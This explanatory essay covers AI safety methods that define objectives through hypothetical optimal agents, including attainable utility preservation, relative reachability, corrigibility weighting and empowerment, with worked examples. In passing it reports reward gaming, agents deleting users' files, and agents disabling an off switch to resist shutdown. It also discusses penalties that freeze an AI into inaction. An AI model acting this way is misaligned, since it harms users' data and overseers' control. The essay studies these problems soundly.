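# Defining an AI's objective by what a hypothetical optimal agent could achieve or would advise

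## The idea and the tools needed to follow it

In most of artificial intelligence (AI), a designer writes down the objective. For example, a chess program gets a point for a win, and a delivery robot gets points for bringing parcels to the right door. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to whatever the program does. Training then adjusts the program through trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

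Some proposals for safe AI define part of the AI's objective by referring to an agent that does not exist. This may be an agent that would pursue a certain goal as well as possible from now on, or a better-informed version of a real person who would say what ought to happen. A hypothetical optimal agent is an imagined agent that pursues a given goal as well as its assumed knowledge and means allow. The real AI only has to estimate something about the imagined agent, not become it or imitate it, and the AI's reward or choice then depends on the estimate.

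### A score or a verdict

The estimate can be a score for how much the hypothetical agent would achieve. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives perhaps the plainest case. In it, an AI earns reward for its present task, such as carrying a box across a room. It earns an extra reward that depends on how well an optimal agent could carry out some unknown later task, starting from the room as the AI leaves it. If the AI breaks a vase on the way, no later agent can put flowers in that vase, and the extra reward falls. The AI never has to do the later task, which is used only to calculate the reward. Two better-known methods also produce scores. Attainable utility preservation penalises an AI for changing what it could itself achieve, and empowerment measures how much information an agent's actions can carry to the later state of the world.

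The AI can also estimate what the imagined agent would recommend, and do that. In this case the agent is usually an idealised adviser, a version of a person with more information and better reasoning. In one simple procedure, the AI estimates how highly a person would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

The AI weighs a score against the reward for its present task, so it will accept a lower score and break the vase if that reward is high enough. A verdict already includes this weighing, because the adviser has compared the loss of the vase with the delay of walking around it. Using a score also requires someone to decide which goals the hypothetical agent pursues. An adviser would work that out itself, but the designer has to specify the adviser, which may be no easier.

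### Why designers try this

Reward functions are easy to get wrong. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes one agent that learned to die on purpose before entering a video-game level where points were initially harder to earn, and another that hit a Pong ball back and forth indefinitely because a learned predictor of reward rated this highly. A reward function can also go wrong by leaving something out. If a reward for crossing a room omits a vase, it gives the vase no value, and an agent that maximises it will break the vase to save a step.

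A designer who sees the mistake can correct the reward function. Turner and colleagues therefore treat specifying an objective as a game of several rounds, in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent acts on it, the designers correct it, and the agent acts again. They judge the whole sequence by the correct reward function, which nobody has written down yet. Most errors affect only one round. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place today can go to the right place tomorrow. But if it has smashed expensive equipment in the meantime, correcting the reward function won't undo the damage.

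Such accidents now happen outside the laboratory, and correcting the instruction afterwards cannot restore files that have no backup. Tom's Hardware reports that an AI agent assigned to renumber pages also destroyed a year of lecture notes (*Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). It also reports that months of work on a TV show disappeared when an agent had access to a production server (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

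The designers do not know the right goal, but they want to be able to pursue it later. The hypothetical agent offers a way to work on preserving that ability without first identifying the goal. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, and broken equipment interferes with making any product that requires it. Turner and colleagues infer that an AI which keeps many goals attainable will probably keep the correct one attainable too, even if it is not on the AI's list.

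The inference assumes that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Turner pointed out that an agent that dies can pursue neither of two goals, while one that becomes faster probably gets better at both. He also said that he had no formal account of why this should happen when he wrote the 2019 paper, and that he began his next paper to find one. His 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, still presents the step from random goals to the correct goal as a hope.

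When the goal belongs to a person, there is another reason to avoid naming it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite work arguing that human goals change and that an observer cannot identify them uniquely. Their AI assesses what a person could attain across a wide range of possible goals. It therefore needs a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, but it forms no beliefs about which goal a person actually has.

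A flat ban on irreversible acts would be simpler, but it would rule out some ordinary tasks. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) observe in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. An AI that must always be able to restore the starting state could therefore never make one, however large the reward. With a suitably weighted score, the AI would still walk around the vase, because the reward it loses by taking slightly longer is smaller than the penalty for breaking the vase. It would also make the omelette, because the reward exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs.

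Turner said in the same interview that methods for keeping options open will have a lot of trouble when an agent must quickly make an irreversible choice that depends on what people really want. A robot that can carry only one object out of a burning house needs to know which object its owner would miss, and it can't work that out from a general aim of keeping options open.

### States, actions and values

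The proposals share a small mathematical vocabulary from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. MIT's course notes *Markov Decision Processes* introduce the model with the example of an unreliable old machine that washes and paints objects.

A state describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here, the state is whether the object in the machine is dirty, clean, painted or ejected, and how it got that way makes no difference. An action is something the agent can do in a state, here pressing the wash, paint or eject button. Actions don't always succeed. Washing leaves the object clean with probability 0.9 and dirty otherwise. Painting a clean object succeeds with probability 0.8. With probability 0.1 the paint misses and the object stays clean, and with probability 0.1 the machine dumps rusty dust on the object and makes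 it dirty.

The reward is the number attached to an action in a state. It is 10 for ejecting a painted object, 0 for ejecting an unpainted one, and −3 for each wash or paint. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as washing an object if it is dirty, painting it if it is clean, and ejecting it if it is painted.

The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, ten points that arrive two steps from now count as 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. MIT's notes give two interpretations of discounting. In the first, money now is worth more than the same money next week because its owner can use or invest it in the meantime. In the second, the process stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, so later rewards count for less because they may never come. The process then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average,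 which is 10 steps when γ = 0.9.

Two quantities do most of the work from here on. The optimal value of a state, V∗(s), is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows the best possible policy. The Q-value, Q∗(s, a), is the total it can expect if it first takes action a, sensible or not, and follows the best policy afterwards. The two are related as follows:

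Q∗(s, a) = (reward for a in s) + γ × (average of V∗ over the states that may follow)

V∗(s) = the largest Q∗(s, a) among the available actions

Suppose an object is already painted and γ = 0.9. Ejecting it gives a reward of 10 and ends the process, so Q∗(painted, eject) = 10. Painting it again gives a reward of −3, leaves it painted, and delays the reward of 10 by one step, so Q∗(painted, paint) = −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. The value of the state is the larger of these, so V∗(painted) = 10.

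A clean object takes more work, because painting may fail:

V∗(clean) = −3 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × V∗(clean) + 0.1 × V∗(dirty))

Together with the matching equation for a dirty object, this gives V∗(clean) ≈ 4.7. Ejecting the clean object immediately would earn nothing, but V∗ measures what an optimal agent could still achieve from that state, so it suits a designer who cares about lost possibilities. Turner and colleagues call this quantity attainable utility, the expected discounted reward an agent would get for a goal if it pursued that goal optimally from a given state onward. An AI can compute it for a goal it never pursues.

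For many goals the calculation is much shorter. Suppose that a goal pays a reward of 1 once, when the agent reaches it, and nothing before or after. Then the discounted total has a single term, and a goal reached in d steps is worth γᵈ. With γ = 0.9, a goal one step away is worth 0.9, a goal two steps away 0.81, and a goal ten steps away about 0.35. A goal already reached is worth 1, and one that the agent can never reach is worth 0. (The paint machine pays at the moment of the action, without discount. In the rule for goals, the reward belongs to the state in which the agent arrives, one step later.)

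If the number of steps is random, the value is the average of γᵈ over the possibilities. This average is not the same as γ raised to the average number of steps. Krakovna and colleagues use the average of γᵈ in their 2020 paper. With γ = 0.9, if an agent is equally likely to arrive after one step or after three, the value is (0.9 + 0.729)/2 = 0.8145, slightly more than the 0.81 for a certain arrival after two. The gap is small here but becomes much larger when the possible delays run from one step to a thousand.

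### A cabinet, a code and a note

The following example is made up and does not come from any of the papers. A person wants to open a cabinet locked with a three-digit code. Each try takes one step, and γ = 0.9. The code is on a note on the desk, and the person has not memorised it. An AI is tidying the desk and might throw the note away.

With the note, the person enters the right code at the first try. The goal is one step away and is worth 0.9.

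Without the note, the person has to guess. There are 1,000 codes, from 000 to 999, all equally likely as far as the person knows. Someone who never repeats a code is equally likely to hit the right one at the first try, the second, or any other up to the thousandth. The value is the average of γᵈ over these cases:

(1/1,000) × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … + 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰)

The sum in the second bracket is a geometric series, equal to 0.9 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.9). Since 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ is practically zero, the sum is about 9, and the value of the goal is about 9/1,000 = 0.009. By throwing the note away, the AI lowers the value of the person's goal from 0.9 to 0.009, a loss of 0.891.

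Suppose that clearing away this last slip of paper earns the AI a reward of 0.1, from which its designers subtract the person's loss multiplied by a weight β. The AI keeps the slip if β × 0.891 is more than 0.1, so for any β above about 0.112. It does so without opening the cabinet or finding out whether the person ever meant to open it. If the person never did, the drawback of this caution is a slightly untidy desk. An AI that works by verdict would do the same without needing the figure 0.891. It would act on what the person would advise after learning what was on the slip, which would presumably be to leave it alone.

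The loss looks nearly total because the discount is heavy. Someone who tries all 1,000 codes is certain to open the cabinet, and at ten seconds a try the search takes less than three hours. But if the discount is read as a chance that the process stops at each step, γ = 0.9 means that the opportunity lasts ten steps on average, or 100 seconds. With γ = 0.999, the goal is worth 0.999 with the note and about 0.632 without it, so the loss shrinks to about 0.367. With no discount, the loss is zero. Krakovna and colleagues made the general point in 2018 that an undiscounted measure of whether the AI could get back to an earlier state penalises only irreversible changes, while a discounted one also penalises reversible changes that take time to undo.

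The figure also depends on assumptions about the person, starting with the choice to measure the person's success rather than the AI's. If the AI stored the code before throwing away the note, it could still open the cabinet on the first try, so a measure of its own abilities would show no loss for this goal.

The outcome also depends on when the imagined attempt begins. A person can retrieve the note from the bin only if they start before the bin lorry takes it away.

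Opening the cabinet is also only one of many goals the person might have. The AI's act helps someone who wants a bare desk or who wants to keep a visitor out of the cabinet. The 0.891 counts for less in the total as the designer includes more such goals and gives them more weight.

The 0.009 depends heavily on what the person knows. Textbook optimal policies, like the one for the paint machine, assume an agent that knows what each action leads to. Such an agent would know the cabinet's code and enter it on the first try with or without the note, so it would lose nothing. The example instead uses the best policy for someone who has no idea which of the 1,000 codes is right.

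Finally, the person in the example can get in only by using the keypad. A crowbar, a locksmith's telephone number or an AI that answers questions about notes it has thrown away would give the person another way in. The designer has to decide which of these count as the person's own means.

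## Measuring what the AI itself could still achieve

In the cabinet example, the loss fell on a person. Two methods from 2018 instead measure what the AI itself could still achieve. When Alexander Turner published attainable utility preservation on the forum LessWrong, under the name TurnTrout, he wrote that measuring what people can achieve is complicated, and that using what the AI can achieve as a stand-in gives better behaviour. What the AI can achieve is also easier to compute, since an AI can learn by trial and error where its actions lead, without being given a model of a person.

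Both methods aim to prevent side effects, which Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines as disruptions of the AI's surroundings that its objective does not require.

### Counting the states that remain reachable

Krakovna and colleagues show that a penalty for side effects is too crude if it depends only on whether the AI can still get back to the baseline, the situation used for comparison. After any irreversible change the AI cannot get back, so the penalty takes its maximum value of 1, whether the AI has broken one vase or a hundred. Once the AI has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the rest.

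In one test world, a box blocks the AI's way. The AI can push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. After pushing the box right, the AI can push it back, but the AI then ends up on the other side of the box, so it cannot restore the starting arrangement exactly. Both pushes get the penalty of 1, so the AI takes the shorter path and pushes the box into the corner.

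Relative reachability, their alternative, considers every state the AI might want to reach. Let R(s, x) be the value, from state s, of a goal that pays 1 once, on reaching state x. The penalty is the average loss:

Penalty = (1/number of states) × sum over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(now, x), 0)

The "max" replaces a negative number with 0, so only losses count and gains cannot cancel them. Pushing the box into the corner removes every state in which the box stands somewhere else, so it is penalized more than pushing the box to the right.

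To see how the penalty grows, suppose ten vases, each whole or broken, are the only things in a room that can change, and ignore discounting. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the AI can reach all of them while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase makes the 512 states in which it is whole unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second brings the total to 0.75, and breaking all ten brings it to about 0.999. The penalty rises with each broken vase, but the first adds slightly more than the other nine together.

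The method also needs the reachability of every state from every other state, which means about a million pairs even for this room. It gives each state the same weight, although people care much more about some states than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

### The attainable utility penalty

Attainable utility preservation uses goals in place of states. The designer supplies a list of reward functions, the auxiliary set. Each describes an auxiliary goal, which the AI is not asked to pursue and which serves only to measure what it could still achieve. For every auxiliary goal, the AI compares the Q-value of the action it is considering with the Q-value of the no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step:

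Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, no-op)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, no-op)|

The hypothetical optimal agent here is the AI itself, assuming it drops its task after action a and pursues the auxiliary goal perfectly. The vertical bars take the absolute value of each difference, so a gain counts as much as a loss. Doing nothing always has a penalty of 0.

Turner and colleagues treat relative reachability as a special case that uses one auxiliary goal for each state and counts only the losses.

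Auxiliary rewards have no natural unit. If a designer multiplied them all by ten, the penalty would grow tenfold although the AI's situation had not changed. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by the total of the Q-values for doing nothing:

Scale(s) = Q₁(s, no-op) + … + Qₙ(s, no-op)

Multiplying the rewards by ten now makes no difference, because the penalty and the scale grow together. Adding a constant to the rewards still matters, because it raises the scale without changing the penalty. A designer can avoid this too by dividing instead by the penalty for some mild action, which in the 2018 version was making a single paperclip.

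The AI's full reward combines the reward R for its task with the scaled penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty matters. Turner and colleagues describe it loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. In their small test worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the AI could not achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equaled the scale, so finishing was worth 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the AI never finished. The default λ was 0.67.

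### How the AI learns the values

The AI starts without knowing any of these Q-values and learns them through Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. Suppose the AI takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. For each auxiliary goal, it computes a new estimate:

New estimate = (auxiliary reward for a in s) + γ × (largest current Q-value in s′)

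It then moves the stored number part of the way towards the estimate. If the stored number is 0.5, the estimate is 0.8 and the learning rate is one half, the new number is 0.65. The estimate uses the largest Q-value of any action in s′, whether or not the AI takes that action next, so the AI can learn how well it could pursue a goal without ever pursuing it.

The AI makes the same update for R_AUP, using a penalty calculated from the current auxiliary tables. Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary goals by default, so each step updated 31 tables.

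The reward for the last table keeps changing while the other 30 tables are still wrong. Turner and colleagues prove that this reward converges if there are finitely many states and actions, the AI keeps trying all of them, and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. The auxiliary Q-values converge, so the penalty converges, and then the Q-values for the combined reward converge too. The proof covers only the final Q-values, so the AI may still break several vases before it learns that they break.

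### Pushing a crate or going round it

In this example with made-up numbers, a crate stands between an AI and its goal. The AI can push the crate into a corner and reach the goal in one step, or go round it and reach the goal in three. With γ = 0.9, the task is worth 0.9 if the AI pushes the crate and 0.9³ = 0.729 if it goes round. Each of three auxiliary goals gives a reward of 1 on arrival, so a goal d steps away is worth 0.9ᵈ. The calculation applies the penalty once, for the choice of route, whereas the full method applies it at every step.

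| | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Total change | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After waiting | 2 steps: 0.810 | 3 steps: 0.729 | 4 steps: 0.656 | 0 | 0 |
| After pushing | 1 step: 0.900 | 4 steps: 0.656 | never: 0 | 0.819 | 0.373 |
| After going round | 3 steps: 0.729 | 2 steps: 0.810 | 4 steps: 0.656 | 0.162 | 0.074 |

The scale is the total after waiting, 0.810 + 0.729 + 0.656 ≈ 2.195. Pushing changes goal A by 0.090, goal B by 0.073 and goal C by 0.656. These add up to 0.819, and 0.819/2.195 ≈ 0.373. (Strictly, a Q-value also covers the step that the action itself takes, which multiplies every value in the table by 0.9. The factor cancels in the division.)

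The AI compares 0.9 − 0.373λ for pushing with 0.729 − 0.074λ for going round. Pushing has a reward 0.171 higher and a penalty about 0.299λ larger, so the AI goes round once λ exceeds 0.171/0.299, or about 0.57. At λ = 0.67, pushing scores 0.650 and going round scores 0.680.

Four fifths of the penalty for pushing comes from goal C, which becomes impossible once the crate is in the corner. The AI has no information that anyone cares about goal C. If the designer had left it off the list, the penalties would have been 0.163/1.539 ≈ 0.106 for pushing and 0.162/1.539 ≈ 0.105 for going round, and the AI would have pushed the crate at any reasonable λ.

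### Why gains count as well as losses

Penalizing an AI for becoming more capable, which seems odd, makes little difference in the crate example. If only losses counted, the threshold for λ would be about 0.58 instead of 0.57.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses so that it applies when an AI prevents its own shutdown. An AI that is switched off can achieve nothing, so if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, preventing it improves the AI's prospects for nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not count this improvement. TurnTrout's post gives an example with three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the AI stays on and 0 if it does not. The AI believes there is a 95% chance that a person will try to switch it off. If it waits, each goal is worth 0.05 on average. Disabling the off switch raises that value to 1, a gain of 0.95, while switching itself off lowers it to 0, a loss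 of 0.05.

The example divides these changes by 0.5, the assumed impact of the reference action, which gives penalties of 1.9 for disabling the switch and 0.1 for self-shutdown. The task's reward is at most 1, so disabling the switch is never worthwhile. This gives the AI a strong reason not to resist shutdown and a weak reason not to bring it about. If only losses were penalized, disabling the switch would carry no penalty.

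Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment. When the penalty compared the AI's situation with one in which it had never acted, agents penalised only for losses disabled an off switch to reach the goal, while agents penalised for both gains and losses left it alone. This protection depends on the comparison looking far enough ahead to include the shutdown.

Krakovna objected, in a comment on TurnTrout's post, that penalising gains could "cripple" an agent, making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. In the crate example, suppose the AI clears a blocked doorway and each of the three goals becomes one step nearer. Every value rises by a ninth, so the scaled penalty is 0.111. That is more than the 0.074 for going round the crate, although clearing the doorway has made nothing harder.

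She also pointed out that the off switch in the test world is ambiguous. It could be a supervisor's signal, which the AI should respect, or an obstacle that happens to stop it, which the AI should remove. Both have the same effect on what the AI can achieve, so a penalty based on that effect treats them the same way, which is wrong in one of the two cases. The AI would need to know who or what operates the switch.

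Researchers have not settled on which changes to penalise. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that compares imagined Q-values with those for doing nothing, much as Turner's does, but penalises only negative changes. Turner's own later proposal penalises only gains, measured on the AI's own task. The AI already has a reason to avoid losses on that task, and his concern was that it would gain power to do the task better.

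### Whether a cautious AI can still be useful

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a broader worry in the comments on Turner's post. He thought it would be hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan, and still let the AI do something useful. Turner had listed the properties a good impact measure should have, and Shah observed that a flat penalty of 1.01 for every action would have all of them except being a natural concept. Under that penalty, an AI that can earn at most 1 would never do anything, and nothing on the list ruled this out.

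Turner and colleagues suggest that designers can start with a large λ and lower it until the AI does its job. In the crate example, the AI stands still when λ is 20, because the penalty for either route outweighs its reward. As λ falls, going round the crate becomes worthwhile at 0.729/0.074, or about 9.9, and pushing it only at 0.9/0.373, or about 2.4. Designers who stop lowering λ once the AI goes round get a useful AI that leaves the crate alone. But this works only because the harmless plan earns more reward per unit of penalty. If a catastrophic plan had the better ratio, the AI would adopt that plan first.

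Shah doubted that ambitious tasks, such as designing an elder-care robot, would turn out so well. Such a design changes what many people can do, and Shah suspected that the penalty would either block it or, with some other task reward, allow a catastrophic plan.

Turner replied that people's approval would help, because people can switch off an AI whose behaviour they dislike, and shutdown changes the AI's prospects for almost every goal. An AI with this penalty therefore has a reason to avoid actions that make shutdown more likely, even if nobody has told it what people value. He added that the task reward should move the AI in roughly the right direction, since an AI rewarded for making paperclips will at least make some. He thought it was much too early to call the combination impossible, since he had worked on the method alone for two months.

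Shah accepted that approval helps but noted that this depends heavily on the circumstances. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, the AI could not deflect it, even knowing that everyone wanted it to, because doing so would be a huge change compared with doing nothing. Relying more on approval also makes the method less independent of human values, and that independence was one of its selling points. Shah thought anyone proposing such a measure should explain why the argument fails for it, but did not claim the argument was a proof.

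Turner later conceded part of this. He wrote that the method probably would not allow an AI to secure the future on its own, since that takes power, and that it restricts well-meaning agents as much as dangerous ones. I think the crate numbers should be read the same way.

*Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, a later critique from an AI Safety Camp project, also argues that neither this method nor relative reachability yet meets the requirements for real-world use.

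### The SafeLife experiment

The early tests used worlds with a few dozen states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks through the grid, creating and destroying cells. In some tasks it earns reward for building grey patterns in marked places, and in others for removing red cells.

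The researchers measured side effects as damage to green cells, which the reward ignores. They compared the green cells at the end of each episode with the arrangement that would have developed without the agent.

A table of Q-values is impractical with billions of states, so neural networks estimated them. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect views of the game. The researchers used these views to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, to reduce each view to a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned the Q-values for that reward. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task reward minus the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This version had no scaling term.

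The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The researchers averaged the results over sets of eight randomly generated levels, with five training runs per set:

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
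| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Surprisingly, the penalty raised the task reward. Turner and his co-authors guess that it happened to guide the agent towards good behaviour while it was learning. A cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting value, prevented more damage in two of the tasks where nothing appeared at random. But where new cells appeared at random, the agent with that penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

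These agents faced the same levels in testing as in training. In separate runs, Turner and colleagues varied the number of levels, going as high as a new level for every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, though even at the worst penalty setting the agent did less damage than with no penalty. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving, the outcome Shah had worried about.

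### What a penalty does during training

Turner has since added a warning to his posts on the method. The posts treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, which he now calls a misconception that can seriously damage a reader's understanding of AI. He thinks reward during training often works more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the network. Reward shapes what the network does, but the network need not end up pursuing it.

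An agent that looks up the best action in a finished table maximises R_AUP, but training a neural network on R_AUP only adjusts the network's behaviour. The network might learn to go round crates because that worked in training, and still do great damage in a situation where the formula would have given a large penalty.

The warning applies less strongly if a separate program calculates the penalty each time the AI acts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes such a method, which replaces the Q-values with scores from several evaluators and adjusts λ after each observed outcome.

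### Giving the penalty a fixed rank

With λ, a large enough task reward can outweigh any impact. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) removes this possibility. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent adds up five utilities, with weights w₁ to w₅ in descending order: deferring to a person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting impact, and doing the task.

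The agent cannot observe the world completely, so it works with a belief, a probability for each possible state. An auxiliary utility gives each state a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it does not. With k auxiliary utilities, the one-step penalty is:

Penalty = (1/k) × sum over i of |average uᵢ under the current belief − average uᵢ under the belief after the action|

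Suppose there are three utilities, and an action lowers the probability that the off switch works from 0.9 to 0.6 without affecting the other two utilities. The penalty is 0.3/3 = 0.1. The formula uses the current belief in place of the no-op, because Nayebi defines doing nothing as leaving the world exactly as it is. The formula contains no optimal policy, so it measures what could still happen only if the designer picks utilities that describe possibilities, as the off-switch utility does.

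The weights have to be far enough apart. If the task utility lies between −B and B, one condition is that w₄ × |c| must exceed 2B × w₅, where c is a constant between −1 and 0. An impact of size |c| then outweighs any possible gain from the task. With B = 1 and |c| = 0.1, w₄ must be more than 20 times w₅. But this makes omelettes impossible again if whole eggs are among the auxiliary utilities and breaking them has an impact of at least |c|.

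Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy under these weights is to wait for a person's permission, tell the truth, keep the switch working and minimise impact, and only then to serve the task. If the agent has learned the utilities imperfectly, the probability of failure is at most a constant times the error.

The theorem for many rounds guarantees much less. It requires a safety margin for impact, which is always smaller than w₄, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of weights that is always larger than 4w₄. This is possible only if γ is below 1/9, which means that a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of a reward now. The upper bound on the probability of failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. For γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, this factor is about 1.1 billion, so the bound would be useful only if the learned utilities were almost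 perfect.

Nayebi writes that current ways of measuring honesty and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but that agents that use tools for hours will need richer training data.

### Whose options the penalty protects

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal (2026)* notes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. An agent can keep its own options while reducing other people's, as the AI in the cabinet example did when it stored the code and threw away the note.

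Putting people's abilities into the same formula would not solve this. Shah pointed out in the 2018 discussion that an AI penalised for any change in what people can achieve would never help them do anything. So a measure built around people has to treat their gains differently from their losses.

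## Measuring what people could achieve

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid world with a factory and a single key to it. Two agents each have to collect wood, a hammer and the key, make a box in the factory, and leave. If the first agent leaves with the key, the second can never make its box. The first agent can still open the factory, so a penalty based on its own abilities gives it little reason to put the key back.

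Measuring what the second agent could achieve gives the AI a reason not to harm that agent's prospects. It can also give the AI a reason to help, if the designer rewards people's gains and penalises only their losses.

### Adding other agents' rewards to the AI's own

The simplest way to do this is a weighted sum. When both agents work at the same time, the first agent's reward becomes:

New reward = α₁ × (its own reward) + α₂ × (the other agent's reward)

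Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call the weights caring coefficients. In their experiment every step costs a point, and the second agent loses another 100 points if it cannot make its box. The second agent follows a fixed routine. With α₁ = 1, the first agent learned one of three routines, depending on α₂:

| α₂ | What the first agent does | Its own reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
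| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. The first agent loses 8 points by waiting and saves the second agent 8, so waiting is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1.

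If the other agents arrive only after the AI has finished, they have no rewards yet for it to add, so it instead adds the total reward they can expect from the state in which it leaves the world. It calculates this from a list of possible value functions with a probability for each, so it does not need to know who will come or what they will want.

The designer still has to decide how to combine the values on the list. In one test, each agent plays with a doll and leaves it somewhere for the next. An AI that added the average value moved the doll closer to most of the other agents. An AI that added only the lowest value on the list put it where the furthest agent's walk was as short as possible. A third version, which gave no credit for improvements, left the doll where it was because moving it would have made one agent worse off.

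The extra reward arrives when the AI finishes, so if others' prospects are poor, the AI may do better by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if every step has a negative reward and future rewards aren't discounted. They don't have a similar remedy for a second problem, which is that different agents' rewards have no common scale. In another of their examples, one agent owns a garden and loses 20 points when anyone walks through it. With a caring coefficient of 10 for the owner, the AI gives up 50 points to build a fence, and a third agent has to take a longer path. If the owner multiplied all their stated rewards by ten, the AI would build the same fence with a coefficient of 1.

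### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

An older measure doesn't depend on anyone's rewards. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity behind several things that help animals and people get by. More money gives a person more options, more sugar gives a bacterium more time to move elsewhere, and players of the board game Othello do better on average when they have more available moves. But counting actions is too crude, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

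Klyubin and his co-authors borrowed a solution from the theory of communication. They treat the agent as a sender. Its actions over the next few steps are the message, and what its sensors register at the end is the received signal. Mutual information measures how much, on average, the signal reveals about the message:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A stands for the actions and S for the final sensor reading. H(S) is the entropy of the reading, which is the uncertainty about it, in bits, for someone who does not know the actions. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does. Empowerment is the channel capacity, the largest value that mutual information can take over all ways of choosing the actions:

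Empowerment = maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions for A

The hypothetical optimal agent in this definition chooses actions only so that an observer of the result could infer as much as possible about the choice. The real agent instead compares the empowerment of the states it could move to and moves to the one with the highest.

The formula becomes much simpler in a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one result. Someone who knows the actions then knows the reading, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) remains. With N possible readings, entropy is largest when all of them are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ N. Therefore:

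Empowerment = log₂(number of distinguishable end states)

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates this with a maze in which an agent can step north, east, south or west, or stay put. Over two steps there are 25 sequences of actions. In the middle of an open floor, these lead to 13 different cells, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. At the closed end of a corridor, they lead to only 3 cells, so its empowerment is about 1.58 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore leave the dead end, even without being given a destination.

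Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose a person has two buttons for two lamps. If each button always lights its own lamp, the person has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If both buttons light a lamp at random, it is zero, although the person still has two actions and two outcomes are still possible.

The agent must also be able to perceive the difference. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect of the firing, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

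### Empowerment as a guide for robots

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose that robots should use empowerment instead of rules written in words. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined three such rules: a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect itself. A robot would have to understand "harm" to follow the first rule, and lawyers still argue over what that word means. But it can calculate empowerment using only a model of which actions lead to which sensor readings, even in situations that no rule-maker foresaw.

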